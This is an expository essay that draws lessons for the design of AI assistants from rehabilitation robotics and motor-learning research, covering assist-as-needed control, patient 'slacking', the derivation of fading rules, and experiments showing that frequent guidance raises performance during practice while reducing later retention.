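# How much an AI assistant should help: lessons from rehabilitation robots about preserving human skill

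## The problem of how much a helper should do

When a therapist, a machine or a piece of software helps a person with a task, someone has to decide how much of the task the helper does. More help usually gives a better immediate result, but it can leave the person less able to do the task alone. Rehabilitation engineers have worked on this trade-off since about 1990, when they began building robots that move the limbs of people recovering from a stroke, which often leaves one arm weak or paralysed. Designers of AI assistants now face a similar trade-off with mental skills such as writing and calculating.

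The pilot study *Robot Fully Assisted Upper-Limb Functional Movements Against Gravity to Drive Recovery* describes a robot at one extreme of assistance. A handle carries the patient's hand along a set path at a set pace, whatever force the patient exerts. The therapist asks the patient to try to follow the handle or move slightly ahead of it, and can check on a monitor how hard the patient is pushing. But the arm completes the reach even if it is entirely paralysed. Similarly, an AI assistant can give a student the full solution to an algebra problem, and the homework will be correct whether the student checks every line or just copies the last one. Both the robot and the assistant can complete the task without the person practising any of it.

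### Performance and learning

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task while the helper is active, and *unassisted performance* is how well they do it without the helper. Assisted performance is a poor guide to unassisted performance. Suppose that lifting an arm to a shelf takes 20 newtons of force, about the weight of two litres of water. A robot that supplies whatever force is missing adds 5 newtons when the patient supplies 15, and 20 when the patient supplies none. The hand reaches the shelf both times, and the better the robot makes up the difference, the less we can learn from the result about what the patient can do alone.

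Switching the helper off solves only part of the problem, because what people can do during practice differs from what they retain. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of research on movement and verbal memory, defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or immediately after practice. It defines learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later use of the skill, including in new circumstances. A student who solves a problem unaided one minute after reading the solution has performed well but may not have learned anything.

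Learning doesn't always show in performance. A newcomer who takes the bus to work every day learns the route, but nobody can observe this until the newcomer has to drive. A violinist who keeps rehearsing a piece after mastering it may sound no better but remember it for longer. Practice can also go smoothly without producing much lasting learning, and Soderstrom and Bjork review practice conditions that raise performance while reducing learning.

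One possible explanation is Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's "new theory of disuse", which gives every memory two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and it governs performance. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is tied to everything else the person knows, and it governs learning. The theory's central assumption is that the higher retrieval strength already is, the less storage strength practice adds. If that is right, a solution on the screen should add little storage strength, because it makes the response about as accessible as it can be before the person has done any work. Effortful practice should add more, and Robert Bjork calls obstacles that help learning in this way "desirable difficulties". But a difficulty that the learner cannot overcome is no longer desirable, so the theory does not justify withholding all help.

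People also cannot be relied on to notice how help is affecting them. According to Soderstrom and Bjork, learners commonly take good performance during practice as a sign that they are learning, so they may prefer conditions that teach them less. A user who sincerely reports that an assistant was helpful may be describing only how well they performed with its help.

### Tests that measure what a person keeps

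Researchers measure learning with two kinds of test. A *retention test* measures unassisted performance some time after practice has ended. A *transfer test* measures unassisted performance on a task that differs from the one practised. The length of the delay matters because a test after ten minutes still reflects much of the temporary benefit of practice. By retention, Pan and Bjork (2020) mean retention over weeks, months and years.

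*Robot-assisted reaching exercise promotes arm movement recovery in chronic hemiparetic stroke* (Kahn, Zygman and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial that used such tests. One group of patients reached for five targets while a motor helped their hand along a rail, and another group made the same number of reaches without the robot. The researchers then tested both groups with the motor off. They tested retention by repeating the reaching tests six months after training, and transfer by having patients reach for a sixth target that was not used in training. They also timed everyday jobs such as buttoning a shirt.

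The same trial shows that "unassisted" needs a precise definition. In some tests, the rail still carried the arm's weight, and only the motor's push was missing. In others, patients reached freely and held up the arm themselves. A patient could do well on the supported test and badly on the free one. Tests of mental skill have the same ambiguity, since a student who takes an exam without an AI assistant may still have a calculator and a formula sheet.

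*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies these distinctions to AI and gives them a notation. *Y* is the immediate output, such as an essay or a piece of code. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the person's unassisted capability before and after a period of use, including retention and transfer. The effect on skill is the change Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, which cannot be inferred from *Y*. Measuring this effect also requires a comparison group, because capability can change for other reasons. Patients regain some movement spontaneously in the first months after a stroke, and *Rehabilitation robots for the treatment of sensorimotor deficits* (Gassert and Dietz, 2018) notes that this recovery is hard to separate from the effect of therapy.

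Fan also distinguishes the kind of help a designer sets from the share of the thinking that the user does. The designer can offer anything from full answers, through hints and feedback, to evaluation of the user's own attempt. This choice influences the user's share but doesn't determine it. One student can click through hints without thinking, while another can use a full answer to check a solution worked out by hand. A therapy robot's design doesn't determine how much the patient does either. Some robots start to help only once the patient pushes hard enough, but Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, warn that a patient may give that one push and then "ride" the robot for the rest of the movement.

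### Four purposes of help

The right amount of help depends on its purpose. Help can restore a lost skill, support learning a new one, maintain an existing one, or substitute for one that a person does not want or cannot have.

A stroke patient relearning to reach for a cup wants to restore a skill. The exercise depends on the patient's own effort, so the helper should help only with what the patient cannot yet do, and help less as strength returns. Too little help is also a mistake, because someone whose arm barely moves cannot practise a full reach alone and may give up.

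A child riding a bicycle with training wheels and the student with the algebra problem are both acquiring a skill. As with the patient, help should shrink towards nothing, but its content differs. The patient usually knows what a reach is but lacks the strength or coordination to make one. The student may not know what a correct solution looks like, and a complete worked example early on can supply information that unaided effort would not produce. Brain damage also limits how far a patient can recover, so the helper may never be able to withdraw completely, whereas a healthy beginner does not have this limit.

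For a translator with twenty years' experience who now starts every job from a machine's draft, the concern is maintenance. The translator already works well unaided, so there is nothing to teach. The danger is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill a person already had. The machine might reasonably write the whole first draft on most days, provided the translator starts some jobs from a blank page. How many is a practical question that theory does not settle. The Bjorks, for example, assume that storage strength, once built up, never disappears, while access to the memory fades with disuse. That would make a neglected skill quicker to recover than to learn afresh, but it does not determine how often to practise.

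When help replaces a skill rather than retraining it, the right amount is as much as the person wants, and success should be measured by how well the person does with the help. As a graduate student at Berkeley, David Reinkensmeyer, later a leading designer of therapy robots, asked a friend with severe cerebral palsy what a robot could do for her. She asked for one that turned the pages of a book. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) recalls programming a $100,000 industrial robot, with a footprint of about a hundred square feet, to do it. The robot worked but was completely impractical. The aim was still sound, and gradually making the robot turn fewer pages would not have improved it. Krebs, Ferraro and colleagues (2004), in *Rehabilitation robotics*, make the same distinction between their own robots, which are tools for therapists, and robots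 that serve as assistive technology for a disabled person.

The purpose of help depends on both the person and the task, so the task alone does not reveal it. The same equation, typed into the same assistant, may come from a pupil with an examination next week or from an engineer who needs the number. Fan distinguishes people who are using a skill from people who are still forming one, and notes that a professional programmer becomes a learner again when faced with an unfamiliar code library. Purposes also change over time. When recovery stops short, a patient may switch from practising steps to using a wheelchair, which replaces the skill that the earlier help was restoring.

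### Where assist-as-needed came from

Therapists adjusted their help by hand long before engineers tried to automate it. In *active assist exercise*, the patient attempts a movement while the therapist supports the limb and adds the force needed to complete it. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer list several reasons for the practice, but note that no study had verified them extensively. One is that it keeps up morale. A stroke patient asked them, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" The exercise also combines the patient's effort with stretching of stiff tissue, produces sensations of normal movement that a weak limb cannot produce alone, and allows more repetitions in a session.

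Machines for moving patients' limbs are older than robots. Gassert and Dietz trace them to a 1910 patent by Theodor Büdingen for an electrically driven "movement cure apparatus", which guided the steps of people with heart disease. In the 1930s Richard Scherb built a cable-driven machine that could move a joint passively, assist the patient's own movement or resist it. Early therapy robots were often stiff and followed their programmed path no matter how the patient pushed. MIT-MANUS, which Neville Hogan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing in 1989, was compliant, meaning that it gave way when the patient pushed. It first went into a hospital in 1994.

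At about the same time, Reinkensmeyer and a fellow student, Peter Lum, were building robots for two-handed exercise at Berkeley. They had few resources for testing on patients, so they cut off the blood flow in their own arms with a cuff to imitate the weakness of a stroke. The review *System Framework of Robotics in Upper Limb Rehabilitation on Poststroke Motor Recovery* describes one of their machines, which trained patients to lift an object with both hands and could complete the lift when the weaker hand lacked the force.

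These projects turned the therapist's habit into an engineering principle called *assist-as-needed*, which means giving the least help that lets the person complete the task, and less as the person improves. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer's 2007 paper, *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, called it a prevailing paradigm of physical rehabilitation. The trial *Effects of robot therapy on upper body kinematics and arm function* uses a simple version. After a target lights up on a screen, the robot applies no force for two seconds. If the patient has not reached the target by then, the robot adds a minimal force toward it.

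Engineers ran into a problem when they tried to make the help continuous. *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance* (Wolbrecht, Chan, Le and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot designed to be as soft to the touch as a therapist's arms. A robot that soft sags by about a third of a metre under the weight of an average arm if it only reacts to errors. Its designers therefore gave it a program that learned from those errors how much force each patient lacked. The patients' own muscles began to do less, the program made up the difference, and the robot gradually took over the lifting.

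Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, call this behaviour *slacking*, an automatic, gradual reduction of a person's effort while errors stay small. A patient can slack in this sense without deciding to stop trying. To counter it, their program keeps lowering the robot's force as long as errors are small, so that the patient has to supply more of the force again. Engineers often build this kind of decline into a controller with a *forgetting factor*, a number below one that multiplies effort or assistance at each attempt, so that it shrinks unless errors raise it again.

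Some related terms come from research on movement learning and machine control. *Haptic guidance* means forces from a device that push a person's movement towards the correct path, much as a therapist moves a patient's arm to demonstrate a movement. The *guidance hypothesis* is the claim that frequent guidance improves performance during practice but makes the learner depend on it, so that performance falls when the guidance stops. *Fading* is the planned withdrawal of help as the learner becomes able to do without it. *Shared autonomy* means that a person and a machine control one task at the same time, with their inputs combined, as when a driver steers and the car corrects its position in the lane.

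## Models of slacking and the controllers built on them

To fade a robot's help at the right speed, an engineer needs to know how fast a person's own effort falls while the robot is helping. Emken and colleagues proposed an equation for this in 2007 and derived a fading rule from it. They studied healthy people on a treadmill instead of patients, because a healthy walker adapts to an unfamiliar force within tens of steps, while recovery from a stroke takes months and is much harder to model.

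### How effort changes from step to step

In the experiment, a light robot attached to the lower leg pushed the leg upwards each time it swung forward. People stepped too high at first and then learned to push down against the force, which the researchers called a "virtual impairment". The leg responds to forces roughly as a spring does, so the height of a step depends on the sum of three forces:

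*K* · *e* = *L* + *R* + *u*

Here *e* is the error, in centimetres above the normal step height. *L* is the load, the upward push of the virtual impairment. *R* is the robot's assistance, and *u* is the force from the walker's muscles. Upward forces are positive, so useful help from the robot or the muscles is negative. *K* is the stiffness of the leg, the force needed to raise the foot by one centimetre.

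The walker's effort then changes from one step to the next:

next *u* = f_H × last *u* − g_H × last *e*

The second term describes learning from error. If the foot rose too high on the last step, the muscles push down harder on the next one, and g_H sets how much harder. The first term produces slacking. The human forgetting factor f_H averaged 0.76 in ten people the researchers had studied earlier. At that value, the muscles supply only 76% of their previous force after a step without error, and about 25% after five such steps. Normally errors grow again before effort falls that far, and effort settles where the decay and the correction balance.

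The equation has no term for motivation or for noticing that help is available. In the model, errors renew effort, so effort falls simply because the robot keeps errors small.

Emken and colleagues had found earlier that a nervous system minimising a combination of error, effort and change in effort would follow this rule, discarding part of even a successful command. Hirashima and Nozaki (2012), in *Learning with Slight Forgetting Optimizes Sensorimotor Transformation in Redundant Motor Systems*, studied the same idea in simulated neural networks. The body has more muscles than most movements require, so many different commands produce the same movement. Learning with a little forgetting can find commands that take less effort, because forgetting gradually removes effort that doesn't affect the result. If this explanation is right, slacking with a robot is a side effect of a process that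 makes ordinary movement efficient.

### Deriving the fading rule

Emken and colleagues wanted the robot to keep two things small on the next step, the error and its own force. They combined the two in a single cost:

*J* = ½ (next *e*)² + ½ λ (next *R*)²

The weight λ sets the penalty on a newton of assistance relative to a centimetre of error. The robot uses whatever force it needs to remove the whole error when λ is zero, and barely helps when λ is very large.

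To minimise this cost function, the robot's computer has to predict the next error. It has the load, the robot's last force and the height of the last step, which the sensors recorded. It uses the spring equation to calculate the muscle force on the last step, then the walker's rule to calculate the muscle force on the next, which leaves the robot's own next force as the only unknown.

One extra newton from the robot changes the next error by 1/*K* centimetres. At the minimum, a small change in the robot's force makes no difference to the cost, so the derivative of *J* is zero:

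(next *e*) / *K* + λ (next *R*) = 0

Replacing the next error with (*L* + next *R* + next *u*) / *K*, and collecting the terms in *R*, gives

next *R* = −(*L* + next *u*) / (1 + λ*K*²)

The bracketed sum, *L* + next *u*, is the part of the load that the walker's muscles are about to leave unopposed. The robot opposes a fixed fraction of it, which is a precise version of assist-as-needed.

The last step is to write the muscle force in terms of what the robot has measured. For a constant load, the rule becomes

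next *R* = f_R × last *R* − *g* × last *e* − *c* × *L*

with f_R = f_H / (1 + λ*K*²), *g* = (f_H*K* − g_H) / (1 + λ*K*²) and *c* = (1 − f_H) / (1 + λ*K*²).

Like the walker's rule, the robot's rule adds a correction for the last error to a fraction of the last force, but it also includes a term for the load. Its forgetting factor f_R is the human factor f_H divided by 1 + λ*K*². If the designer penalizes assistance at all, λ is positive and the divisor is greater than one. So f_R must be smaller than f_H, which means the robot's help must fade faster than the walker's effort.

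Intuitively, the robot and the walker both respond to the same error and both reduce their force when it is small, so the one whose force fades more slowly ends up supplying more of the total.

### A worked example

Emken and colleagues used the averages from their earlier group, which were *K* = 3.0 newtons per centimetre, g_H = 0.80 newtons per centimetre and f_H = 0.76. They chose λ = 0.1 because it gave a reasonable balance in simulation. With these values, λ*K*² is 0.9, the divisor is 1.9, and f_R is 0.76 / 1.9 = 0.40. The other two constants are *g* = 0.78 and *c* = 0.126.

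The forces settle when each "next" value equals the "last" one. The walker's rule then gives *u* = −3.33*e*, and the condition for minimum cost gives *R* = −3.33*e*. The two numbers match by coincidence. Putting both into the spring equation gives *e* = *L* / 9.67. The robot cancels 3.33 / 9.67 of the load, or about 34%, and the muscles cancel the same share. The remaining 31% lifts the foot.

Suppose the load is 30 newtons, about the weight of three litres of water. In the model, without the robot, the foot rises 10 centimetres too high on the first step, and the error settles at 4.7 centimetres as the muscles respond. With the robot, the first error is only 4.7 centimetres, because the robot supplies 15.8 newtons at once. Its help falls to 10.3 newtons as the walker learns and stays there, with the foot still 3.1 centimetres too high.

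The balance depends heavily on λ. Solving the same equations for other weights gives these results:

| Weight λ | f_R | Robot's share of the load | Muscles' share of the load | Final error for a 30-newton load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 84% | 8% | 0.8 cm |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 34% | 34% | 3.1 cm |
| 1 | 0.08 | 5% | 50% | 4.5 cm |
| No robot | – | 0% | 53% | 4.7 cm |

When the weight λ is low, the walker's steps are neat but their muscles are idle, while a high weight leaves the walker with nearly all the work and nearly all the error. The best force can be calculated for a given λ, but λ itself must be chosen separately. The researchers acknowledged this and described their controller as optimal in a technical sense but not necessarily for therapy or learning.

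Suppose someone sets f_R to 0.90 by hand and leaves *g* and *c* unchanged. The robot's force falls by only a tenth at each step, while the walker's falls by about a quarter. The equations settle with the robot cancelling about 112% of the load, so it pushes down harder than the load pushes up. The foot ends slightly too low, and the muscles have no useful work left.

With the other constants fixed, the robot's share rises smoothly as f_R increases past f_H, from 34% at f_R = 0.40 to 69% at 0.76 and 112% at 0.90. The inequality holds for the rule that minimizes a given cost function, and a small violation does little harm.

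### The test on the treadmill

Ten healthy adults aged 23 to 39 tried the controller. Each first walked 100 steps against the load alone. After 100 ordinary steps to wash out what they had learned, they walked 200 more with the load and the assistance together. The load peaked at about 6% of body weight.

The researchers occasionally switched off both forces without warning. Someone who has learned to push down against the load keeps doing so for a moment and steps too low. This *after-effect* shows how much of the load the person had learned to oppose.

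With f_R set to its derived value, the first steps under load were much closer to normal than without assistance. The assistance declined over the following steps but never reached zero. After-effects tended to be smaller than after practice without the robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Four of the ten participants also walked with f_R set to 0.90. The robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the load for these four. Their after-effects were significantly smaller than after practice against the full load, so they had learned less of the task even though their assisted steps looked good.

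These figures are close to the calculated 112% partly by chance. The worked example measures error from the normal step height, but the robot in the experiment measured it from the height at which each walker had settled under the load alone. With that reference point, the same equations give about 17% for the derived factor and 57% for 0.90. With either reference point, the slower fading roughly triples the robot's share, which is the prediction the experiment supports. But the experiment compared only two values of f_R, one of them in four people, so it gives little evidence of where between them the problem begins.

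### Making room for normal variation

The help stayed above zero for two reasons. First, when the robot's force is already tiny, reducing it further barely lowers the cost function, while the remaining error still adds to it, so the minimum always includes some help. Second, step height still varied after people had adapted, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 centimetres in this group, and the robot responded to each random high step as if the walker needed more help.

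Emken and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding a tolerance band. They multiplied the error correction and the load term by a number β that depends on the size of the last error. It is close to zero in the middle of the band, about one half at the edge, and close to one well outside. In the middle of the band the rule therefore reduces to

next *R* = f_R × last *R*

With f_R at 0.40, five good steps in a row reduce the help to about 1% of its starting value. The researchers centred the band on each walker's settled step height and extended it three standard deviations above and below it, so it covered 99.7% of that person's normal variation.

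With the band, the help fell to zero in all ten people. It came back briefly when someone stepped near the edge, then faded again. After-effects did not differ significantly from those after unassisted practice, and the researchers concluded that the walkers had learned the whole task. But they had not differed significantly without the band either, so the clearer evidence for the band is that the help disappeared.

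The drawback is a loose standard, because three standard deviations is almost four centimetres on average and the robot does little to correct a step within that range. This is suitable when any step of roughly the right height will do, but would be less suitable for a task that demands precision. The width of the band, like λ, has to be chosen separately because the model does not determine it.

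### From healthy walkers to patients

Even when the fading rule works, people adapt to the load more slowly than they would with no help, because the robot exposes them to it gradually. In earlier work, Emken and Reinkensmeyer had sped up the same kind of learning by briefly making errors larger. Emken and colleagues concluded that assistance suits tasks in which large errors are dangerous or discouraging, such as walking, but may be the wrong choice where people can make mistakes safely.

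The researchers were also cautious about applying the model to patients. Their robot created the load, so its computer had an exact value for *L*, which a therapist doesn't have for a patient. A stroke can also cause stiffness, fatigue, loss of sensation and unwanted coupling between muscles, none of which is represented by a single upward force. The timescales also differ, and the researchers wondered whether the step number in their equations could stand for a training session instead, but they did not test this.

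A later model, by Casadio and Sanguineti, did use data from patients. They followed nine people with long-standing strokes through ten sessions of robot-assisted arm training, in work reviewed in *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2013). In their model, a patient's voluntary control on the next trial is the sum of three parts: a retained fraction of current control, learning that depends on how well the last movement went, and a term that depends on the size of the robot's force. The model therefore separates ordinary forgetting from the reduction of effort in response to help, which Emken's f_H combines.

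When the two researchers fitted the model to each patient, greater assistance had a negative effect that was significant only in the few least impaired patients. This makes sense because someone who can barely lift an arm has little effort to withdraw. In the severely impaired patients, recovery was greater when performance was better, not when errors were larger. This is a problem for any rule that treats error as the only driver of learning. For these patients, help that produces a successful movement may itself support learning.

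Casadio and colleagues call the treadmill model's implications for recovery "largely speculative" and note that, as of 2013, no clinical trial had tested the slacking hypothesis directly. The more recent *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* interprets the nine-patient data more strongly, citing the smaller gains of patients who slacked more. It also proposes that too much assistance makes the exercise less challenging, which reduces motivation and therefore effort. In the treadmill equation, effort decays automatically, without any loss of motivation. A more engaging exercise should help if motivation is the cause, but might do little if the decay is automatic.

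*Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* reports no slacking among stroke survivors or healthy walkers when a robot helped them lift the foot, although the researchers had expected both groups to start relying on it. The patients could see on a display how well each step had gone, and the researchers suspect that this kept them motivated. Most of the healthy walkers' trials had no such display, but their longest continuous spell of assistance lasted only 50 steps, which may have been too short for reliance to develop. These explanations suggest that slacking depends on conditions designers can change, including what the person sees.

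### A controller that learns the patient's weakness

Wolbrecht and colleagues applied the forgetting term, used earlier on a treadmill, to a robot that assists the arms of people who have had a stroke. The robot, Pneu-WREX, is an air-powered exoskeleton that supports the arm in three dimensions. The force a patient lacks varies with the position of the hand, so the program has to learn a map of that force across hand positions.

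The map covers the space in front of the patient with 120 points, ten centimetres apart. Each point stores three numbers, one per direction, representing the force that the patient cannot supply when the hand is there. When the hand lags behind a moving target on a screen, the program raises the numbers for nearby points. The forgetting term continuously lowers the numbers, mainly at points close to the hand, so practising reaches to the left does not erase the numbers learned for reaching to the right.

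To set the forgetting rate, the researchers asked a few people to let the arm go limp and raised the rate until the robot could no longer carry the hand into a target 2.5 centimetres wide. They then used the highest rate at which it still could. At that rate even the weakest patient finishes the movement, but so does a patient who makes no effort, so the forgetting term can encourage effort but not require it.

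Eleven people with long-standing strokes took part. With the robot's help, all of them, including those with severe impairments, reached seven targets spread across more than half a metre. The researchers then used a simpler exercise to isolate the effect of forgetting. Patients followed a target from side to side at chest height, 20 times with the forgetting term and 20 times without it.

Without forgetting, the robot ended up supporting nearly the full weight of every patient's arm, however mild the impairment, even though patients were told to move actively throughout. The force rose gradually over the repetitions until it matched what the robot needed for a limp arm. With forgetting, the support settled at a level that varied linearly with the patient's score on the Fugl-Meyer, a 66-point clinical scale of arm movement, so patients with milder impairment got less support. The average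 tracking error was larger than without forgetting but stayed under two centimetres.

In another version, patients relaxed for the first five repetitions while the robot learned to carry the limp arm, and then began to take part. With forgetting, the robot's force fell once they joined in, and it fell most for the least impaired patients. Without forgetting, the force stayed high for everyone. The program had already learned to lift the whole arm, and because the arm was now in the right place, there was no error to make it reduce the force.

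These results show slacking in patients more directly than the treadmill study does. The team measured the robot's force, not muscle activity, but the arm has to be held up, so the patient was not supporting whatever weight the robot carried. They did not test whether the extra effort improved recovery, but they noted that their controller would allow a clean test, because two groups of patients could make the same movements with different forgetting rates and therefore different amounts of effort.

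### Other rules for setting the help

Most assistive controllers are simpler than these. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe a large family of controllers that act like a spring between the limb and the correct path, pulling harder the further the limb strays. Many apply no force within a zone around the path, like Emken's tolerance band. Some turn this zone into a tunnel, where the patient moves freely along the path but meets a soft wall on either side. A moving wall behind the hand can also push the patient along if they get stuck. A spring pulls less when the patient does well, but its stiffness stays the same until someone changes it.

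Other devices, such as the arm support T-WREX, only take some weight off the limb. T-WREX does this with elastic bands, which the therapist adds or removes as the patient's strength changes. Such a support cannot move a passive arm through an exercise, so the patient has to produce the movement.

Another approach ties help to effort. Sensors on the skin pick up the electrical activity of the muscles, and the robot adds force in proportion to it. A patient who stops trying gets no help, which seems to address slacking directly. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* suggests that results may depend on whether help is contingent on the patient's intention or effort. But the signals change with sweat and sensor placement, so someone has to recalibrate the sensors for every session. If a patient's damaged nervous system activates the wrong muscles, the robot may also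 amplify the wrong movement.

#### Help after an attempt

Triggered controllers wait before they help, like the robot mentioned earlier that held back for two seconds. The trigger can be a time limit, a large enough error, or a push, movement or muscle activity above some threshold. In a common version that Casadio and colleagues describe, a stiff robot finishes the movement once the patient's time is up. The amount of help then adjusts to the patient without any formula. The robot does half the movement for a patient who gets halfway and none of it for one who finishes in time. A patient who cannot start the movement gets a completely passive exercise.

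Wolbrecht and colleagues object that having the robot wait before it helps splits one movement into a patient's part and a robot's part, and that the robot is usually stiff enough to finish its part without any effort from the patient. Their own controller blends the two contributions throughout the movement. But the waiting period shows clearly how the patient performs unassisted on every attempt, which continuous blending does not.

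#### Changes between attempts

Many controllers keep their settings fixed during a movement and change them afterwards. Dalla Gasperina, Roveda and colleagues (2021), in *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*, give the general form:

next setting = *f* × last setting + *g* × last error

The setting can be a force, a stiffness or the time allowed for a movement, and Emken's rule is one member of this family. The points above about forgetting apply to *f*. If *f* equals one, a perfect attempt leaves the help unchanged, and over time the settings can drift to whatever gives the best performance, regardless of what the patient contributes. An early adaptive program for MIT-MANUS used an *f* of one, though it did give patients more time and a different stiffness depending on how well they performed.

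Engineers have built many variations. One ankle brace counted how often the foot slapped the ground in the last five steps. It reduced its stiffness by a fixed amount if there were no slaps and increased it in proportion if there were more than two. Colombo and colleagues built a program that adjusted the length of the movement and the number of parts in the task, as well as the type of help. Its decisions about when a patient should advance closely matched those of therapists. Squeri and colleagues used a statistical method to keep average performance near a chosen level, so that help fell automatically as the patient improved.

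One controller for the Lokomat, a robot that moves the legs during treadmill walking, became stiffer when it detected little effort and softer when it detected more. This protects a patient who is too weak to walk alone. But it also gives the most help to a patient who has stopped trying, and measurements of effort alone don't distinguish the two.

#### Estimating how the person responds

Li and colleagues treated the robot and the person as two players in a game. *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, by Drnach and Ting, explains the method. Both players push on the same handle, and each has a strategy, meaning a rule that turns errors into forces. The robot compares the movement it predicted with the movement that occurred, uses the difference to estimate the person's strategy, and then adjusts its own.

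If the person's forces are too weak to finish the reach, the robot adds more force. As the person improves, it moves from helping to resisting, and it can even push the handle away from the target to make the task harder. Emken's controller, by contrast, only reduces its help to zero. Li and colleagues tested their controller with healthy people and in simulations. The simulated people included one who slowly regained strength and one whose behaviour varied a great deal.

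#### Learning a rule by trial and error

In *AR3n*, Pareek, Nisar and Kesavadas (2023) let software find the rule through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and keeps those that earn a higher score. The task was tracing shapes with a robotic pen. The program used the last half-second of tracking errors to choose how strongly to pull the pen back to the line. Its score fell with error, the amount of force and abrupt changes in force. The first two penalties resemble Emken's cost function, and the researchers again set their weights by trial.

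The program trained on virtual patients instead of people. Each virtual patient had one force along the line, one towards it, and a random "wind" that pushed the pen off course. Training took about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. But the virtual patients never reduced their effort when help arrived, so the program could not learn to deal with slacking. It also gave little weight to the future. It made 50 decisions a second and halved the weight of a result for each further step ahead, so a result a tenth of a second away counted for about 3%. The score did not include what the person would later be able to do alone.

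Eight healthy people then tried to trace shapes with their weaker hand while the screen reversed their movements. Four trained with the new controller and four with a simple one that pushed back only when the error passed a fixed limit. People using the simple controller tended to let the robot hold them at that limit, which kept them roughly on course with little effort. Once the robot stopped helping, three of the four people who had trained with the new controller made significantly smaller errors, compared with none of those who had used the simple one. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the test came only minutes after practice, so it cannot show that anyone retained the skill.

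#### Separating effort from help

An error-based rule cannot distinguish a small error achieved by the person's work from one achieved by the robot's. In *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, Kim, Moon and Choi (2026) try to separate the two by giving their controller two adjustable settings instead of one. The first determines how strongly the robot pulls towards the target, and the second determines how strongly it responds to the user's own push. A hundred times a second, the program predicts the next fifth of a second and chooses both settings to balance accuracy, the user's contribution and the amount of assistance.

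One healthy participant followed a circling target while deliberately contributing too little, then about the right amount, then too much. The average setting for the robot's pull fell from 0.68 in the first stage to 0.43 in the second and 0.38 in the third. In the third stage, the robot slightly resisted the participant.

To simulate slacking, the researchers then fed three controllers the same artificial record of a user's push, which dropped to 45% of its normal level for ten seconds. A purely error-based controller increased its help almost at once, and their version of Wolbrecht's controller eventually did the same. The new controller also increased the robot's pull, but it reduced its response to the user. As the new controller calculates it, the user's share of the force was 28%, compared with 60% and 54% for the other two.

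Kim and colleagues count the lower figure as a success because it reveals missing effort that good tracking conceals with the other controllers. A therapist could act on that information. But the artificial user could not respond to the robot, so the test shows that the controller can detect slacking, not that it can reduce it. The controller still responded to slacking by doing more of the work. It also tracked the circle less accurately than the Wolbrecht version, with a typical error of 32 millimetres against 22.

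Effort is hard to measure because a limp arm also exerts force on a robot through its weight and stiffness. *Assist-as-Needed Control for Upper Limb Rehabilitation*, another design from 2026, addresses this by first recording the forces that occur while the robot moves a passive arm through eating and drinking motions. A neural network learns to predict these forces, and the controller treats only the difference from the prediction as the patient's participation. The predictions were good for some directions of force but weaker for others, and where they are wrong, the controller can mistake the arm's weight for a lack of effort.

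## Laboratory experiments on guidance and movement learning

Psychologists were studying whether help reduces learning as well as effort long before therapy robots existed. Most of their experiments involved healthy students and simple movements, and the help was usually information about errors. Robots help by exerting force, so these findings don't automatically apply to them.

### The guidance hypothesis

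People practising a movement often can't tell exactly how well it went. *Knowledge of results* is feedback about their score, such as "50 milliseconds too slow", that someone else gives them after the attempt. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) reported in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* that experiments had consistently found that more frequent or more precise feedback of this kind improved performance during practice, but that almost none had tested people again later without it.

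Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter pointed out this gap in a 1984 review. In the few experiments that did include a later test, people who had received less feedback performed worse during practice but better on the test. The reviewers explained this with the guidance hypothesis. Feedback after every attempt tells learners how to correct the next one, so practice goes well. But it also lets them neglect other information, such as how the movement felt, which they would need to judge the movement themselves. Once the feedback stops, they may drift off target without noticing.

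The US Army had a practical reason to fund Schmidt and Shapiro's work. An instructor on a rifle range can report every hit and miss, but smoke or dust on a battlefield may hide where a shot went.

### Testing feedback about errors

The early experiments were flawed because two research teams gave every learner ten pieces of feedback in total but varied the number of attempts. People who received feedback on 10% of their attempts therefore made 100 attempts, while those who received it every time made ten. The first group may have done better on the later test simply because they had practised more.

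Schmidt and Shapiro removed this difference. In their first experiment, students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to finish in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group made 102 attempts and heard their time after each one. Another group also made 102 attempts but heard their time only after every third one. Two days later, without feedback, the second group's errors were slightly but not significantly smaller.

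A second experiment, with 72 students, produced a clearer result. Each student made 140 attempts at a target time of one second. Some saw a graph of their result after every attempt, while others saw their results together after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average timing bias, meaning how far a student's times were from the target on average, was 22 milliseconds with feedback after every attempt and 52 with summaries of 15. A test ten minutes later found no significant difference between the groups. After two days the order had reversed, and the average bias was about half as large with summaries of 15 as with feedback after every attempt. One sentence in the paper swaps these last two averages, but the paper's summary and discussion both support the direction given here.

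The benefit appeared only in the bias. Students' consistency from one attempt to the next did not differ significantly, which suggests less frequent feedback did not give them finer control of the movement. Schmidt and Shapiro thought waiting for feedback might have taught students to notice their own errors. In another experiment, they asked some students to guess their time before hearing it. Guessing made no significant difference during practice or ten minutes later.

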